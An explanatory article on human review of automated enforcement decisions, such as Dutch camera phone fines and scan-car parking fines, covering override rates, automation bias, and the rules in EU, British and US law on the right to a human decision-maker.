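# Human override and the right to a human operator in automated law enforcement

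## Where a person can step into an automated enforcement decision

Automated law enforcement is the use of cameras, matching software and statistical scores to pick out people whom the authorities may then fine, stop, penalise or detain. Beyond policing, it includes parking and traffic fines, border screening, penalties for benefit fraud, and the risk scores that judges read before deciding whether to release a defendant. In each case, a computer flags a person or vehicle as having broken a rule, matching someone wanted or posing a risk. Some flags prove wrong once somebody checks the facts. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* points out that these systems can affect thousands or even millions of people because they run automatically and at scale.

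Human oversight is the usual safeguard on government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents that call for it, mostly in the hope that an official will catch the software's mistakes. An operator is the official or contractor who sees the system's output and can accept or reject it, and an override is an operator's decision to depart from that output. How much protection this gives depends a good deal on where in the process the operator can step in and who can ask for one. The process for an ordinary traffic fine has several points where an operator can step in.

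### One fine, from camera to court

In October 2023 a police camera photographed Tim Hanssen driving on the A2 motorway near Weert, in the south of the Netherlands. The camera was part of Monocam, a system whose software looks for phones in drivers' hands. In November he was fined €380 for holding a phone at the wheel, plus €9 in administrative costs. Hanssen, who works with AI, found the photograph and saw that he was scratching his head with his free hand. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 860* gathers ten reports of the case. Slashdot's *AI Expert Falsely Fined By Automated AI System* blamed the human reviewers as well as the software.

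*Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025) evaluates, for the justice ministry's research centre, the 1990 Dutch statute on traffic fines. The authorities issued nearly eight million fines under the statute in 2024, and about three-quarters of fines begin with an automatic detection. Photographs from speed cameras and from the newest cameras for detecting phone use by drivers go to the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB), where enforcement officers manually check whether each one shows an offence. This is the first point at which a person can stop a fine, and the law allows officers not to impose one even when the offence is clear.

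Under the statute, though, the officer checks only whether the conduct took place. Nobody at this stage considers whether the driver had an excuse, and the agency's computer sets the amount from a fixed tariff. The volume of cases is also high. According to NL Times, Dutch fines for holding a phone or similar device rose from 165,408 in 2024 to 248,020 in 2025, and cameras introduced that year detected more than 73,000 of these offences. That figure counts fines, so it excludes any photographs that officers rejected.

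The notice then goes to the vehicle's registered keeper without evidence. For camera fines, the keeper can look up the photograph on the CJIB's website, which can reveal a mistake. PhoneArena's *Phone camera confusion leads to a hefty fine for this driver* reports that a Dutch woman, Floortje, obtained her picture and saw that her phone was in its holder and she was holding an ice pack. A keeper who pays without looking at the photograph won't discover such a mistake. If the keeper does nothing, surcharges for late payment can triple the fine.

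A keeper who disagrees can appeal to the public prosecutor, free of charge. Staff at the prosecution service's central processing office handle the appeal in writing. They check whether the fine was justified even if the driver has not disputed the offence, and they can cancel or reduce it. They have sixteen weeks, which they can extend by ten. Anyone who wants to explain the matter to a person must ask by a set date, and the conversation normally takes place by telephone. But De Wilde and Nauta report that from August 2022 the office was short of staff and routinely heard nobody, including people who had asked. In response, the appeal court took 25% off the fines of people who had no professional representative. Hearings resumed in October 2023, about a month before Hanssen's notice arrived.

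After the prosecutor's decision, the driver can go to a judge of the local court, provided they first pay a deposit, and in some cases then to a court of appeal. One judge told de Wilde and Nauta that people often first see the available photographs at this late stage. Courts sometimes cancel camera fines. *'Unreliable': AI Road Camera Case Thrown Out by Aussie Court* (Cardinal, 2026) describes a $410 phone fine from New South Wales for an alleged offence in June 2025. A court dismissed the case because the prosecution could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the driver was touching the phone.

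Just over 6% of the Dutch fines in 2023 led to an appeal to the prosecutor, and under 1% reached a judge. A third of the appeals to the prosecutor ended with the fine annulled, which is about 2% of the fines.

### Three human roles

The CJIB officer with the photograph carries out a prior check, a human review of the flag before any action against the person. The agency starts the check and sets its terms, including how long an officer may spend on a picture. If the officer rejects the flag, no action follows, and the driver never learns that a camera flagged the car. The driver cannot ask for a more careful review at this stage because he or she does not yet know about the flag.

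A judge at a bail hearing is in a different position. The judge has to release or detain the defendant whatever the software produces, and the risk score is one more factor to consider. A police officer whose screen shows a possible match with a wanted person is in a similar position, but has far less time. In this role the operator must follow or override a recommendation, and letting the matter drop is itself a decision. The official's ordinary duties start the process. The person affected may be present, and may even have a lawyer who argues against the score, but cannot decide how much weight the official gives it. An override can also go against the person. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations for release and detain the defendant.

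Review on request is the prosecutor's role in the Dutch chain. A human looks at the case only after the affected person asks, usually when the decision has already taken effect. This is the only role that the affected person controls, but to use it they must read the notice, understand that they can object, find the evidence and meet the deadline. Green objects that such a right burdens people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack both the means and the knowledge to use it.

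Green also doubts that the reviewer will decide any better than the machine. The Dutch figures count slightly against this, because a reviewer who annuls one fine in three is doing more than approving earlier decisions. The reviewer also has the driver's side of the story, which the officer at the prior check lacked. Still, an annulment does not show that the camera was wrong. The prosecutor also annuls fines because the car was out on a short commercial rental or had been stolen.

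A human check before a decision can undermine a person's right to human review afterwards. European data protection law gives people special protection against solely automated decisions, which are those made without meaningful human involvement. Green observes that such laws can give agencies an incentive to add a superficial prior check, which may be enough under the letter of the law to avoid the restrictions. If it does, the person loses the right to demand human review and gets a check they can neither see nor influence.

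### What the override rate leaves out

The override rate, the share of flags or recommendations that operators reject, is the simplest measure of what operators do. An agency can calculate it from its own records without knowing who was guilty. A rate close to zero may mean that operators approve every output without checking it. But the rate includes both correct and mistaken rejections. A wrongly flagged person needs a corrective override, in which the operator replaces a wrong output with a correct decision.

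Suppose a camera system raises 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong, and two offices each check the same batch. Office A has careful staff, while Office B rejects flags at random.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong flags rejected (corrective overrides) | 90 | 10 |
| Correct flags rejected | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong flags that become fines | 10 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

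Both offices send out 900 fines. In Office A's batch, 10 are wrong, or about 1.1%. In Office B's batch, 90 are wrong, or 10%, the same proportion as among the original flags. Office B's overrides spared ten innocent drivers by luck and let off ninety guilty ones, without making the remaining fines any more reliable. The two offices have the same override rate, so that rate alone doesn't show the difference in their accuracy.

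A higher override rate is not necessarily better, either. An office that rejected just 20 flags, all of them wrong, would have an override rate of 2% and leave 80 errors, fewer than Office B leaves with its 10%. The rate also depends on the machine's accuracy. If only 10 flags in 1,000 were wrong, perfect operators would reject 1%, and a critic who knew only that figure might accuse them of rubber-stamping. To interpret an override rate, one has to know how many flags were wrong and how many of those the operators caught.

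The best-known reason to expect real offices to fall short of Office A is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It leads people to follow wrong advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag. An officer who sees only the photographs the software has selected can make only the first mistake, because drivers the camera missed never come up for review. Automation bias would produce a low override rate. Green reads the research, much of it experimental, as showing that people also reject accurate recommendations while relying on inaccurate ones, so they tend to override the machine in the wrong cases. The override rate would hide this failure, since an office with that habit would look active and independent, and its figures would resemble Office B's.

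### Errors that nobody reports

The table is easy to fill in because the example specifies which flags are wrong, but a real agency seldom knows this. When an operator rejects a flag, the file normally closes without a notice being sent, so nobody complains and no one finds out whether the driver was holding a phone. The agency can count its rejections but cannot split them into correct and mistaken ones, the 90 and the 10 in the table.

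When an operator accepts a mistaken flag, the mistake usually comes to light only if the person objects. Paying the fine can close the matter permanently. Avinash Singh, a lawyer who defends such cases, told the Australian motoring site carsales that a driver who wants to contest a camera detection in court must choose to do so before paying.

Figures on overturned fines can mislead, as in Western Australia, which introduced AI-assisted road safety cameras in late 2025. Ho (2026) reported in *About 2,000 fines withdrawn since AI road safety cameras introduced in WA* that the authorities had withdrawn about 2,000 seatbelt fines, worth $1.1 million, within six months. The road safety minister, Reece Whitby, said that less than 4% of 53,000 detected offences had been overturned, which he took to mean that most people accepted their fines and realised they had done wrong. But Cardinal reports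 that, by Whitby's own account, the transport department had approved 60% of appeals against the cameras' fines.

If all 2,000 withdrawals came from appeals, and appeals succeeded at that rate, there were roughly 3,300 appeals, about 6% of the detections. There is no result for the other 49,700 or so. The 60% rate should not be applied to them, because drivers with a good case are more likely to object than drivers who know they were unbelted. The minister made the opposite mistake by treating everyone who paid without appealing as guilty. Some surely were, but others may have decided that an appeal was not worth the trouble, or may never have looked at the picture. If one in ten of the unappealed fines would have been overturned on review, that would be almost 5,000 more, well over twice the number withdrawn. The published percentages do not rule this out. *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026),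 a political statement critical of the state government, made the same point as a complaint about fairness, saying that drivers who had paid were now watching others have identical fines withdrawn.

A single percentage from an agency, whether of flags rejected or of fines overturned, is weak evidence of how well human override works. Three questions need separate evidence. The first is whether the person can reach a human who has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. The rules provide part of the answer, but the state of the hearings in the Netherlands in 2022 shows why practice needs checking too. The second is how often operators override the system, which can be counted from their logs where an agency keeps and publishes them. The third is whether they override the right cases. To find out, somebody has to go back to a sample of the flags, including those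 that were rejected and those that led to fines paid without challenge, and establish what actually happened.

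## The legal right to a human decision-maker in Europe, Britain and the United States

In the European Union, Britain and the United States, a driver wrongly fined by a traffic camera can eventually put the case to a human. Most of that protection comes from ordinary law on fines, hearings and appeals, much of it older than the software. The EU and Britain also have special rules for automated decisions, but these apply mainly when no human took part in the decision, and the person affected usually can't tell whether one did.

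### Police decisions and municipal fines in the EU

Police forces in the EU handle personal data under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him or her. A state can pass a law authorising such decisions, but the law must contain appropriate safeguards, including at least a right to obtain human intervention from the controller (the body responsible for the data, such as the police force). Decisions based on especially sensitive data, including biometric data that identify a person, also need suitable protective measures.

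A directive binds governments, so a flagged person normally relies on the national law that implements it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most other uses of personal data, applies directly. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

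Fines don't rest on a contract or on consent, so an authority that issues them automatically will nearly always need a law authorising it to do so. Article 22 is worded more weakly than the police directive on this point, because it requires only that the law contain "suitable measures" to protect the person. The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, when it interpreted those measures as including the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision.

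Whether the directive or the GDPR applies depends on who is handling the data and why. The directive covers police, prosecutors and other bodies with criminal-law powers when they handle data to prevent, investigate or punish criminal offences. It therefore applies when an officer stops someone because a camera matched the person's face to a watchlist, while the GDPR applies when a city collects a parking charge as a local tax.

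Traffic fines fall between the two, since many countries have moved minor offences out of their criminal codes. National law's classification of an offence is not decisive. In a 2021 case about Latvian penalty points (C-439/19), the Court of Justice treated traffic offences as criminal for data protection purposes although Latvian law classified them as administrative. It still applied the GDPR to the road safety agency that disclosed the points, because the agency was not acting as a law enforcement body. A driver with a municipal camera fine may have to work out whether the city was prosecuting an offence before knowing which article to cite.

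### When a human has already taken part

Both articles cover only decisions that are "solely" automated. If a camera flags a driver and an officer glances at the photograph for two seconds before approving the fine, the authority can argue that a human made the decision, so neither the prohibition nor the right to human intervention applies. Green warned about this kind of superficial prior check.

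The data protection authorities of the member states answered this argument in joint guidelines in 2018. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and an employee who routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines give a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence as an example of an automated decision.

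The test is sensible but hard for an outsider to apply, because the driver has only a notice and perhaps a photograph, while the authority holds the records of how long the officer looked, what else was on the screen and how many flags the officer rejected that day. A GDPR access request can help. People may ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and in 2025 the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that this includes the procedure and principles actually applied. But the GDPR guarantees that information only for decisions that fall under Article 22, so the driver may have to show that the human check was a sham before getting the evidence to prove it.

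In its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, kept the weights secret and maintained that the lender took the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The Court of Justice reasoned that if producing the score didn't count as a decision, the agency would escape Article 22 and the lender would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as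 a prohibition, which binds the organisation even if nobody invokes it.

In many enforcement systems, software or a contractor similarly produces a flag, and an official acts on it. If officials act on nearly every flag, a lawyer can argue that the flag was the decision, despite the official's signature. The argument is by analogy because SCHUFA applied the GDPR to a private loan, although Article 11 of the police directive uses the same phrase, "based solely on automated processing".

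The test also shares a weakness with the override rate, because a court that counted only how often officers agree with the machine could not tell careless approval from careful checks of an accurate camera. This problem does not arise for airline passengers, because a separate directive, which the Court of Justice interpreted in 2022, requires a human to review every automated match.

A driver who loses the argument about "solely" still has a much older right to a fair hearing before an independent court, which Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees to anyone facing a criminal charge. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights applied Article 6 to a driver fined 60 marks after colliding with a parked car, even though Germany had reclassified such offences as regulatory. States may let an official impose the fine as long as the driver can challenge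 it in court afterwards. The right applies whether a camera or a constable recorded the offence, and regardless of how carefully anyone checked the picture, but the driver has to go to court to use it.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and on the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. These duties apply whether or not a decision was solely automated. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

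These duties nearly define meaningful human review, but they don't give the flagged person a right to request it. The authorities that supervise the Act are responsible for enforcing them.

Remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database, has a stricter rule. Before a deployer acts on an identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate, but the general duty of human oversight still applies. The exception has a practical argument for it, because an officer in the street has little time before the person walks away. But it can also remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm, since a wrong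 match can lead to an arrest.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a person whom a decision seriously affects to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, apart from safety components of critical infrastructure. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from Agent Liability EU, points out that the right differs from Article 22 of the GDPR mainly by extending to decisions in which a human took part. However, the deployer can give the explanation without reviewing or changing the decision.

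Most of these provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes. Articles 14 and 26 are in those sections. The legislators postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late.

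For systems already in use by the new date, the duties apply only after a significant change in design, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under the recitals, which explain the purpose of the changes, this grace period applies to a model rather than an individual device, so once one unit is lawfully in service, later units of the same unchanged design also qualify. A police force could therefore keep installing an old model of camera after December 2027 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

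The Omnibus also relaxed the duty to train staff. The original text required deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their employees had a sufficient understanding of AI. Deployers must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation, is in a different chapter from the postponed sections. It has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. The right concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Existing systems also have a grace period. A police force could rely on both points to refuse an explanation today. The person could reply that Annex III is already enacted and that the legislators chose not to postpone Article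 86 when they postponed so much else. Both readings are arguable, and the right is too uncertain to rely on until a court chooses between them.

A driver fined for holding a phone has a further difficulty, because none of the law enforcement entries in Annex III plainly describes a camera that detects phones in drivers' hands. The entries include lie detectors, tools for assessing the reliability of evidence and predictions of whether someone will offend.

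Some of the EU AI Act's protections already apply. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned the police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, except for a few listed purposes and under strict conditions. Even when the police may use it, they cannot base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on its output. Article 5 also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime.

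A separate proposal to amend the GDPR, not yet law, is also called the "Digital Omnibus". Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, criticised the European Commission's version of Article 22 for loosening the necessity test. Under that version, a company might be able to justify automated decisions because it had designed its service around them. The test concerns contracts, so the change would matter far more to borrowers than to people who receive fines.

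The member states' governments in the Council seem to have little interest in changing Article 22. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that a first Council compromise had removed several of the changes to the GDPR and the e-privacy rules that EDRi, a digital rights network, considered most dangerous. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists GDPR amendments but none to Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now Article 22 stands as enacted in 2016, and the AI regulation expressly leaves both the GDPR and the police directive unaffected,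 apart from special provisions on sensitive data and on testing.

### British police rules since February 2026

Britain kept both European data protection laws after leaving the EU and has since rewritten the parts on automated decisions. For the police and other criminal justice bodies, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced sections 49 and 50 of the Data Protection Act 2018 with sections 50A to 50D. These came fully into force on 5 February 2026. The government's guidance *Data Use and Access Act 2025* gives that date for most of the data protection changes. Pages published before then by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, may still describe the old law.

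Under the old law, the police could not take a solely automated decision with significant adverse effects unless another law required or authorised it. Now they may, subject to safeguards. The prohibition still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as biometric data used to identify someone, but the police can take even those automatically if the person explicitly consents or a law requires or authorises it. Organisations outside law enforcement that rely on a legal authorisation to use sensitive data must also show a substantial public interest.

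The new Act puts the regulators' view of token checks into statute. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about which cases do or don't involve a human meaningfully. For the police, those regulations can also amend the definition. A future government could use this power to decide whether a two-second approval counts as meaningful involvement.

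The threshold for human involvement is much lower for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. Nobody has to use that opportunity, so an "accept" button on a screen nobody reads might be enough to avoid the rule.

A police force that makes a solely automated decision about a person must have measures in place to inform them about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to challenge the decision. The new sections set no deadline for any of these steps, although ministers can add one. The old section 50 gave the person a month to ask for a reconsideration and the authority a month to respond.

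All four safeguards fall away if the authority needs an exemption for one of five reasons:

- to avoid obstructing an official or legal inquiry, investigation or procedure;
- to avoid prejudicing the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of crime, or the execution of criminal penalties;
- to protect public security;
- to safeguard national security;
- to protect the rights and freedoms of others.

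In return, the authority must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This helps people who would never have asked for a human review. But the authority doesn't have to tell the person or hear their side, so the reviewer may have no more information than the machine had. The secrecy makes sense in a covert investigation, but it is harder to justify for a traffic fine, where the driver has already received the notice.

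None of the four safeguards applies if an officer was meaningfully involved from the start. This will often be the case with live facial recognition, because an officer decides whether to stop the person. It will also be the case with many camera fines, where the driver has to rely on the criminal courts instead.

### Notice and a hearing in the United States

No federal statute gives Americans a general right to a human decision-maker. They rely instead on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which applies when any level of government takes away liberty or property. Due process mainly requires notice and an opportunity to be heard by an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much of a hearing a person gets using a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error together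 with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

A traffic fine carries little weight under the first of these factors, so the procedure can be slow and simple. In *City of Los Angeles v. David* (2003), a motorist had paid $134.50 to recover a towed car and waited 27 days for a hearing. The Supreme Court found no violation because he had lost only the temporary use of the money. In *Idris v. City of Chicago* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld a system of $90 red-light camera fines that made owners liable regardless of who was driving. The Constitution requires far more when the police take someone into custody. After an arrest without a warrant, a judge or magistrate must generally decide within 48 hours whether there was probable cause.

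Under due process, a driver gets a hearing whether or not an officer approved the photograph, so the "solely" problem does not arise. But due process generally does not require a city to have anyone look at the photograph before sending the notice. A hearing also doesn't help much if the person can't examine the evidence. Houston teachers' jobs depended on scores from secret software, and in 2017 a federal court in Texas let their due process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check the scores for mistakes. However, a dismissal is a far bigger loss than a traffic fine, and courts consider the size of the loss under *Mathews*.

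Federal agencies also have to follow a memorandum that the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *Memo 25-21* (2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It presumes that many law enforcement uses are high-impact, including identifying suspects, biometric identification and risk assessments for bail or sentencing. It presumes the same of fraud detection in government services. An agency cannot avoid the rules merely by having an official oversee the system.

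For these uses, agencies must train their operators, ensure suitable human oversight and give the people affected "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". They can adapt an existing appeals process, which should not burden the individual unnecessarily. This is a fairly loose guarantee for the individual, because the memorandum sets no fixed deadline and each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Limited pilot programmes are exempt, as are systems that only follow rules written by people, which would exempt a camera that reports every car above a set speed. A 2024 memorandum also required agencies to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable, with exceptions for criminal investigations, but the 2025 version dropped that requirement.

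Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which run much of federal law enforcement, had not posted updated inventories. Homeland Security agents were using an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database. Someone may still review the app's matches, but the public doesn't have the updated inventory that was supposed to show this.

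The memorandum covers only federal agencies, but states and cities issue nearly all traffic fines. A few states have their own rules for particular technologies. In Washington State, a law in force since 2021 requires meaningful human review when state or local agencies use facial recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. Maryland has barred its police since October 2024 from treating a facial recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause. Neither law applies to fines from speed or phone cameras.

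### The same wrong fine in three places

A driver who did nothing wrong can still receive a camera fine, as Hanssen did on the A2. The procedures below apply when that fine is a Dutch traffic fine, a police phone fine in England, or a speed-camera notice in New York City.

| | Netherlands | England | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must consider the driver's case | The public prosecutor | A magistrates' court, if the driver refuses the fixed penalty | An administrative law judge |
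| Driver's deadline | Six weeks from the decision | 21 days to answer the court notice | 30 days from the notice |
| Next step | A judge, within six weeks of the prosecutor's decision | An appeal to the Crown Court, within 21 days | An appeal within the agency, within 30 days of the ruling |
| Extra right if no human meaningfully checked the flag | Human intervention under EU data protection law | Information, representations, human intervention and a challenge | None |

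A Dutch driver who appeals doesn't need to show that no one checked the camera's output, because the prosecutor must consider the appeal either way. The law gives the prosecutor up to half a year to answer.

In England the driver can write to the police and ask them to look at the photograph again, but the police have no fixed deadline for answering. The car's keeper must normally reply within 28 days when asked to name the driver, even if the accusation is wrong. Paying the fixed penalty ends the matter, so a driver who wants a court to decide must turn it down and plead not guilty, at the risk of a larger fine and costs. The prosecution must then prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

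In New York, a technician employed by the city inspects the images and swears a certificate, which counts as proof of the violation unless the owner rebuts it. The owner can dispute the notice online, by post or in person. If the appeal within the agency fails, a state court can review the decision, but the owner must bring the case within four months. The federal memorandum does not apply because a city issued the notice.

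Under data protection law, the Dutch and English drivers can also request a copy of the photograph and of the other data about them. English police normally have a month to respond. A Dutch authority has a month if the GDPR applies, but under the police directive it must answer "without undue delay". A driver who suspects that nobody really looked at the picture can also demand human intervention and complain to the data protection regulator. Neither step pauses the deadlines on the fine, so a driver who waits for the regulator's reply before appealing may miss the six-week or 21-day limit.

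## Parking fines from camera cars in the Netherlands

Dutch cities charge for parking as a local tax, so a parking fine is handled differently from the phone fine that Tim Hanssen received. A driver who hasn't paid gets an additional tax assessment from the city, and the public prosecutor isn't involved. This assessment, commonly called a fine, consists of the unpaid parking charge plus enforcement costs, which national rules capped at €78.80 in 2025. In at least 40 municipalities, the process can start with a scan car, which photographs parked vehicles and reads their number plates as it drives past.

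The fullest account of the practice is *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026) by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which questioned nine municipalities that use scan cars. From their answers and public sources, the authority estimates that the cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year, leading to 3 to 5 million fines. It considers more than 10% of those fines unjustified.

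### From the street to the fine

Enforcement teams decide where the scan cars go. In some cities, they use software that takes account of where drivers have failed to pay before. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns that relying on past fines could concentrate checks on certain neighbourhoods. Suppliers reply that their software also sets a minimum number of checks for every district.

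The driver of the camera car switches the cameras on and off with paddles to avoid photographing oncoming traffic. Software reads each plate and looks it up in the National Parking Register, which lists permits and payments by number plate. If the software finds a valid parking right, the system deletes the photographs and no human looks at the case. Otherwise, it flags the car and forwards the plate and photographs for review.

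In all nine municipalities a human assesses every flagged car before the city imposes a fine. The authority gave a different impression in its press statement, carried in Blik op Nieuws' *AP*, when it said that a fine follows automatically if nobody has paid.

The operator usually works in a closed office and sees several photographs of the car and its surroundings, next to the plate number as the software read it. Many systems also show the car's history of fines or parking and its registered colour and model, which can reveal a misread plate. The operator then clicks a button to choose whether to impose the fine. Employers set no time limit, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that operators go through dozens of images a minute.

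Municipalities differ in what they do when the photographs leave room for doubt. Some leave the whole decision to the operator at the desk, while others send an officer to the car if the operator is unsure. In two of the nine, an officer always goes, and the scan car only makes a first selection. (The study's main text counts four municipalities with desk review only, its annex five.)

Gemeente Den Haag's *Werkprotocol Fiscaal Handhaven* (2022) sets out how The Hague handles doubtful cases. Municipal staff review the photographs, and if a case doesn't clearly meet every condition for a fine, a colleague rides out on one of about twenty scooters to look at the car.

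Elsewhere the operator often works for a contractor. In six of the nine municipalities, private parking companies check parked cars, collect the money and handle objections. The fine is still legally the municipality's decision, but a driver who objects may be asking the company that imposed it to overturn it.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens publishes no override rate. The nearest figure comes from Gemeente Rotterdam's *Uitsplitsing redenen opgelegde parkeerboetes* (2024), a letter from an alderman to the city council. Since the third quarter of 2023, a second employee has repeated about a fifth of the assessments and corrected 1.5% of those, dropping the fine in three-quarters of the corrections. The low correction rate is weak evidence that the other fines were right, because both employees look at the same photographs.

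### What the photographs leave out

Stopping to load or unload goods, or to let a passenger out, doesn't count as parking under the parking tax rules, so the driver owes no tax. An officer on foot can check for this by walking round the car, waiting a minute or asking. In a photograph taken from a passing camera car, a van with its doors closed looks the same whether the driver is delivering goods or having lunch.

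Disabled parking cards cause a similar problem. The card belongs to a person rather than a car, lies behind the windscreen and isn't in the register by default, so an operator who can't see it in the picture may fine someone entitled to park there. Holders can now link their card to up to three number plates through an app, but they need a digital government login.

The plate reader also makes mistakes. According to Gemeente Rotterdam, it regularly confuses X with K, 5 with S, I with L and R with B, and operators don't always notice. When they miss an error, the bill goes to the owner of another car. In 2023 the city began showing operators the difficult characters larger and in a different colour, but by mid-2024 the results were below expectations.

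Sometimes the photograph and the plate are correct but the register is wrong, because the city hasn't recorded a permit change or a system was down when the scan car passed. Some parking companies therefore repeat the lookup at night, when the data should be up to date again. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that automation bias can make all these problems worse, since an operator who trusts the system may not notice that the pictures don't show enough to make a decision.

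### One fine in ten

The estimate starts from averages across the nine municipalities, where every 1,000 scans led to 11 fines and two objections, one of them successful. Nationally, drivers successfully contest about 10% of fines. Some drivers who are wrongly fined never object, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concludes that the true share of wrong fines must be higher. Its press statement put the number of wrong fines at about 500,000 a year.

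The authority shows how a small error rate adds up at scale by supposing that, in every 1,000 scans, one more driver gets a wrong fine and doesn't object. That makes two wrong fines per 1,000 scans, an error rate of only 0.2%, but at 370 million scans a year it comes to about 750,000 wrong fines, or 15% of all fines. The second wrong fine is an assumption, which a city could test only by checking a sample of uncontested fines.

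The authority also concludes that scan cars have sharply increased the share of unjustified fines. Its evidence doesn't support this. In an earlier chapter of the study, the authority acknowledges that its data are too incomplete to compare enforcement with and without scan cars.

The press statement's 40% to 62% is the share of objections that succeed. DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) presented it as the share of motorists who persevere until the fine is annulled, which implies that the others gave up. In 2025, the public broadcaster NOS asked the four largest cities for the share of objections that succeed. The magazine Linda reported the answers as 75% in Utrecht and Rotterdam, 66% in Amsterdam and 37% in The Hague. The authority's sample covered at least partly different cities, so the two ranges needn't match.

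"One in nine", by contrast, is a share of all fines. It comes from a survey of 18 municipalities by the newspaper De Telegraaf, which Autovisie's *Scanauto’s maken veel fouten* summarised. *Zuverlässigkeit von Scan-Fahrzeugen in Amsterdam (2025)* (2026), a chart by the German transport think tank Agora Verkehrswende, gives the Amsterdam figures for both calculations.

| | Fines contested | Objections upheld | Fines cancelled on objection, as a share of all fines |
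|---|---|---|---|
| Nine municipalities (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) | about 18% | about half | about 9% |
| 18 municipalities (Autovisie) | almost 20% | over half | about 11% |
| Rotterdam, 2023 (Gemeente Rotterdam) | 18% | 72% | 13% |
| Amsterdam, 2025 (Agora Verkehrswende) | 18% | 64% | 11% |

The success rate of objections varies considerably between cities, but the share of all fines that cities cancel stays close to one in ten. Differences in leniency are a likelier explanation for the gap between Amsterdam and The Hague than on-site checks alone, since both cities send someone to the car in doubtful cases.

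### What a successful objection proves

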